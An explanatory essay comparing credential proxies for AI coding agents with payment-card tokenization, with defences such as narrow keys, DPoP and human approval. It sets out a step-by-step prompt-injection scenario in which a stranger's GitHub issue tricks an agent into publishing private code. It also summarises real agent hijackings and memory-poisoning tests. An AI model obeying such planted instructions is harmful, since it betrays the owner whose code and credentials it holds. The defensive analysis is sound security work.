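In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested credential substitution on a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. A program in the vault's sandbox got an authenticated answer from GitHub, although the request it had prepared contained no key. The researchers also searched the program's settings and 12 places where software commonly stores credentials, and found none. Three echo services, which send back the requests they receive, got no key from the vault. The vault passed all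 16 checks, but the researchers didn't test redirects or a permitted site that an attacker had taken over.

One connection failed because the vault put the key for FRED, an economic data service, in a header instead of in the web address, where FRED requires it. No key leaked, but a program that held its own key could have corrected the mistake, so hiding the key is slightly less convenient. Otherwise the premise holds at least as well for agents as for shops.

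### What a thief can do with the placeholder

In its 2011 guidelines, the Council wrote that a token needs no protection only if it has "no value to an attacker". By itself, `__GITHUB_TOKEN__` passes that test, because GitHub would reject it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The malware used AI tools installed on those computers to search for secrets. If it had found placeholders instead, the attackers could not have used them elsewhere.

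The placeholder is much more useful to someone who can also reach the proxy. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that keeps GitHub keys and other credentials in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent gets "the proxy interface, not the raw credentials", but can still use the keys through the proxy for anything it allows. A placeholder with access to its proxy is therefore a high-value token, like a payment token that can start a charge without revealing the PAN.

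*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists credential theft and misuse as separate threats. In theft, the attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. In misuse, the agent keeps its credential, and the attacker manipulates the agent into using its legitimate access for the attacker's purposes.

A thief with the real GitHub key could use it from any computer until somebody revoked it, and the shop's proxy would log nothing. An attacker who only controls the agent has to send every request through the proxy, which can log or refuse it. DataRobot, which sells AI software, argues in its article *Credentials should never reach the model* that a proxy turns theft into, at worst, an attempted misuse "that scope and policy can still catch". That is a fair description of the best case, but it depends on somebody writing a policy that would catch the misuse.

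### The confused deputy

Programmers call this kind of misuse the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to act on other people's requests, and it is confused if someone gets it to use those permissions for an unintended purpose. In Norm Hardy's original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user named that file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

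The shoe shop's agent could become a confused deputy like this:

1. A stranger posts an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, about the public size calculator. It complains about half sizes, then asks for the fix to include the code of the owner's other projects "for compatibility".
2. The developer tells the agent to deal with the new issues.
3. The agent reads the issue and asks GitHub for the private website code. The request goes to api.github.com, so the proxy inserts the key.
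4. The agent puts the private code in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read, on the public repository. The proxy inserts the key again.
5. The stranger reads the pull request.

Nobody stole the key, and the agent never contacted a suspicious website. Ganesan describes a 2025 case that followed the same pattern, in which a malicious issue led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. In a 2026 case, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running on automated build servers, and they leaked secrets through the code-hosting site itself. A list of permitted hosts can't prevent this, because the attacker collects the data from a host that the agent needs for its work.

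A payment server is much harder to confuse than an agent. If a customer types "refund all my orders" in the delivery notes, the server stores the words as text and issues no refund. Ordinary software can also be a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler shows, but a programmer can usually fix each case. With agents, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the malicious request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. The service that ultimately receives the call can check the caller's credential, but it can't detect that a stranger's text prompted the call.

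Security specialists disagree somewhat about the underlying cause of the confused deputy problem in AI agents. The SANS Institute writes that an agent becomes a confused deputy because of how it operates, not because of "a configuration error". The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. Its *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* treats prompt injection as only the means of attack and identifies the tool that fetches data for the model as the deputy.

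If the tool is the main problem, it should check what the person asking is allowed to see. That would work for a medical assistant, since patients have no right to each other's records. It wouldn't help the shoe shop, because the developer is allowed to read the private code and to publish pull requests, and the trouble comes from doing the first and then the second at a stranger's suggestion.

Better models could reduce the risk, but so far they seem to help mainly against credential leaks, which a credential proxy already prevents. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents with malicious instructions planted in the files they use as memory, ten times for each attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never leaked a credential, while weaker models sometimes did. A second attack, which a proxy doesn't prevent, tried to make the agents use a tool without permission. It succeeded at a high rate on almost every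 model, with GPT-5.2 as the exception. The two attacks used different files, so the comparison isn't exact, and newer models may do better.

Kenney and colleagues reach a similar view of their own company's vault. Using expert judgment rather than measurements, they scored each threat out of 25 (likelihood times impact) before and after adding the vault. The risk from pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from prompt injection in material the agent reads fell only from 25 to 12. They say the most valuable next step would be to run a standard set of injection attacks against an agent with a vault.

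### How much one key permits

A PAN can be used for more than one payment, but its holder can only ask the issuer for money, and the issuer checks each request against the account. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal access token gives a program all of its owner's abilities except those the token's permissions exclude. The shoe shop's developer can read, change or delete the private code, so an agent with the developer's unrestricted token can too.

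The harm can also spread beyond GitHub and lead to more thefts, whereas a thief who spends £60 on a stolen card doesn't get more cards by doing so. An agent tricked into editing the checkout page could plant a skimmer there and steal the card numbers of every later customer. The Shai-Hulud worm, which Ganesan also describes, stole credentials for GitHub and for npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and used them to publish copies of itself in the victims' packages.

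Storing a key in a vault doesn't limit what the key can do. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from overly broad access at 20 before adding their vault and 15 afterwards, the smallest improvement among the serious threats. Reducing that risk further requires a narrower key. In March 2025, GitHub fully released fine-grained personal access tokens, which can be limited to chosen repositories and actions. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) listed several uses the tokens didn't support, such as contributing to a repository as an outside collaborator. GitHub also said it wanted organizations to eventually be able to disable the older, broader tokens.

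If the agent that reads public issues has a key only for the size calculator, the attack fails at step 3 because GitHub refuses the request for the private code. The developer can use a second agent, with a different key, to work on the website. Giving one agent both placeholders would bring the problem back, since the malicious issue could contain instructions to use each in turn.

The proxy can impose similar limits on a broad key by allowing only web addresses that belong to the size calculator. But GitHub also accepts requests in GraphQL, a query language, and those all go to the path `/graphql`, whichever repository they concern. The developer therefore has to block that path or use a proxy that can read the queries.

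Many developers don't yet use credentials this precise. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of those servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which makes it easier to issue narrow, expiring credentials.

### Is the agent outside the trusted zone?

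If the Council's scope rules are applied by analogy, the coding agent is in scope, like the shoe shop's refund tool. The agent never sees the key, but each of its requests makes the proxy exchange a placeholder for it.

A defender of credential proxies could object that this is too strict. If the proxy works properly, an intruder who controls the agent can't learn the key, so perhaps the agent should count as outside under the more general test in PCI DSS 4.0.1.

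However, an agent that can trigger the swap is inside the zone the shoe shop has to protect, even if it doesn't hold the GitHub key. PCI DSS can focus on keeping card numbers secret because banks and card networks protect the money separately. The shop needs to protect its code, which the agent can read and change, and the key matters only because it gives access to that code.

The proxy does take other things out of that zone. Before *Caging the Agents* introduced its proxy, an audit had found credentials in start-up scripts, working folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Once those places hold only placeholders, the company has fewer files to guard and fewer keys to replace after a break-in. A shop reduces its scope in much the same way when it replaces the PANs in its order database with tokens.

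The agent must also be unable to bypass the boundary. DataRobot warns about an agent that brings its own credential. The stranger's issue could include a key for the stranger's own GitHub account and ask the agent to upload the private code there. The request would still go to api.github.com, and a proxy that only looks for placeholders would pass the stranger's key through unchanged. An intruder with a Checkout.com account could get a key past a payment proxy in the same way. The shop's proxy should therefore reject any credential the agent supplies. Hartman adds that the network should block direct connections to protected services, because a compromised agent can't be relied on to use the broker voluntarily.

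### Detecting and undoing the damage

Card payments have safeguards that can work after a fraudulent charge. The issuer looks for unusual spending, and a cardholder who spots a false charge can dispute it. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. The issuer or the merchant usually bears the rest of the loss, which gives both a reason to prevent fraud.

API keys have no such general arrangement. In February 2026, a thief used a small Mexican company's key for Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The company normally spent about $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. It asked Google for relief but had received no reduction by 5 March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The developers said Google's support staff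 had cited "shared responsibility", VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* reports.

A card issuer would probably have blocked such spending long before it reached $82,000, partly because the issuer might have had to pay. A company that sells access to a model has less incentive to step in, since it charges for the thief's usage unless it forgives the bill. VPNCentral points out that Google's budget alerts warn customers but don't stop the spending. A proxy could replace some of an issuer's protection by enforcing a hard limit of, say, $20 a day, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the key and used it outside the proxy.

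A bill can be refunded, and the shoe shop can restore altered code from its history on GitHub, but nobody can make the private code private again once a stranger has copied it. An agent's owner therefore needs to stop some actions beforehand, whereas the card system can let a doubtful payment through and correct it later.

Hartman proposes checking whether each request fits the agent's task. A request for the website code would look odd from an agent working on the size calculator. But coding agents often have good reasons to look at related projects, so a strict check would produce many false alarms. Hartman also suggests planting decoy credentials that no honest task would use, which could reveal an agent searching for secrets. The stranger's issue wouldn't trigger a decoy, because it only leads the agent to use the credential it already has.

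Human approval is better suited to this case. The shop could let the agent read and write code freely but require the developer to approve every public pull request. The developer might then notice the checkout code in a change to the size calculator. People stop reading approval requests that come too often, so Hartman recommends limiting their number and occasionally testing the approver with a harmless request made to look suspicious.

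It may also be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. Ganesan notes that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses, so GitHub's records could attribute the leak to the developer. PCI SSC recommends making one named person responsible for what an AI system does. The shop's manager would then know whom to ask about the leak, but it would still be unclear whether the shop, the agent's maker or GitHub should pay for it.

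### Who checks the proxy?

Credential proxies have no equivalent of PCI DSS. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a research survey, finds that agent software still lacks standard practices for protecting credentials. Many frameworks come with instructions to keep keys in unencrypted settings, where another program on the same computer may be able to read them.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of the Corvic vault did not verify how it encrypts stored keys, whether it keeps customers separate, what its administrators can see, or whether it really deletes a credential. An independent assessor would ask about all four, and customers can do little to check them from the outside.

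The lack of an outside check on credential proxies matters most for hosted services that hold keys for thousands of customers. For a proxy that runs on the developer's own computer and holds a handful of keys, a formal audit would cost far more than it was worth. Several proxies are also open source and small enough for a competent programmer to read, which is rarely true of a commercial card vault. Even for card vaults, compliance with PCI DSS doesn't prove that the vault is safe.

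### What GitHub would have to do

Network tokens are safer than PANs because the card networks changed their systems to check which merchant is using each token. A credential proxy doesn't require GitHub to change anything, because GitHub still receives an ordinary request with an ordinary key. That lets developers use proxies with almost any service today, but it also means that GitHub can't tell whether a request came from the proxy or from a thief with a copy of the key.

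The nearest equivalent of a cryptogram is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the technical standard also known as RFC 9449, describe how it works:

1. The program creates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps to itself.
2. It requests an OAuth access token and signs the request. The login server ties the OAuth access token to the program's public key.
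3. With each later request, the program sends a freshly signed proof. This covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the OAuth access token.
4. The service checks the signature and refuses the request if the proof doesn't match.

With DPoP, a thief who copies the OAuth access token can't use it without the private key. However, a standard DPoP proof covers less than a phone's cryptogram, because it leaves out the body of the request. It would confirm that the shoe shop's agent asked to open a pull request, but not what the pull request contained.

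Signing the body as well wouldn't stop the stranger's attack, because the agent would sign the malicious pull request itself. Fett and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which a malicious script runs inside a web application and uses the OAuth access token through it. They see "most likely no feasible defense" at that level except keeping such scripts out, and they leave the threat outside the standard. For an agent, the equivalent would be preventing prompt injection altogether, which developers can't yet do reliably.

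Few services seem to support DPoP. API Evangelist's *DPoP* reports that none of the 26,641 API providers in its catalogue declares it, though the catalogue covers published descriptions and could miss services that support DPoP without saying so. By contrast, API Evangelist's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)* counts 4,173 uses of plain bearer authentication across 14,195 published descriptions. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) explains that the login server has to issue bound OAuth access tokens and the service has to check them. Services do not make this check for GitHub's personal access tokens or for most OAuth access tokens for business software.

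Hartman recommends giving agents short-lived credentials where possible and using a proxy as the fallback. Posta would use a proxy first, because so few services can enforce the binding and even a short-lived credential can leak from an agent. Posta's article promotes a commercial proxy, but its point about adoption is sound. Hartman's fallback offers a partial compromise, in which the proxy itself checks a DPoP proof from the agent before inserting the real key. A thief who copied the agent's login for the proxy then couldn't use it from another computer, and GitHub wouldn't have to change anything.

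Short-lived credentials spread much faster in 2026. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes an agent that switched from personal access tokens, which its operators replaced monthly, to GitHub credentials that last 60 minutes. On average, a credential stolen at a random moment would remain valid for about 15 days under the monthly schedule and 30 minutes under the hourly one.

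In June 2026, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* that agents running in its automated workflows could use a built-in credential instead of a personal access token. An analyst quoted in *GitHub removes PAT requirement for agentic workflows* said this ties an agent's authority to a single run rather than to a person. A shop could then set permissions for each job, such as fixing a size calculator, without giving the agent access to a developer's account.

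Workload identity goes further by removing the stored key. The platform that runs a program issues a signed statement of the program's identity, and the service exchanges the statement for a temporary credential. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability for Claude on 17 June. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) had announced support for it in the company's agent workflows a few weeks earlier.

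Cooperation between companies is harder. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes plans to test a method that lets an employer's login system decide which outside services an agent may use. Posta notes that both the login system and the outside service have to support the method, and that GitHub doesn't accept such permissions from other companies' login systems. Even where the method works, something still has to store the OAuth access token it produces.

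For the shoe shop, the available measures compare like this:

| Measure | If a thief copies the real credential | If a stranger's issue tricks the agent | Does GitHub have to support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder and proxy | The agent has no real credential to copy | No protection from a host rule alone | No |
| 60-minute credential | Useless within an hour | No protection, since the attack takes minutes | Yes, and it does |
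| DPoP | Useless without the private key | No protection | Yes, and its personal access tokens don't |
| Key for the public repository only | Private code stays safe | Private code stays safe | Yes, and it does |
| Approval before publishing | No protection | Stops the leak if the developer reads carefully | No |

Ganesan proposes combining most of these. A separate program would keep a different key for each service in secure hardware and sign requests for the agent. The developer would sign a "mandate" with a passkey, the kind of login a phone unlocks with a fingerprint. The mandate would list the permitted services, actions and repositories and set an expiry date. Risky actions would need fresh approval on the developer's phone.

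Nobody has fully built this system, and the strongest version needs services to verify the agent's signatures. Ganesan also accepts that an attacker could misuse any service the mandate permits. If the shop's developer signed a mandate that let the agent read the private code and publish pull requests without approval, the attack in the stranger's issue would still work.
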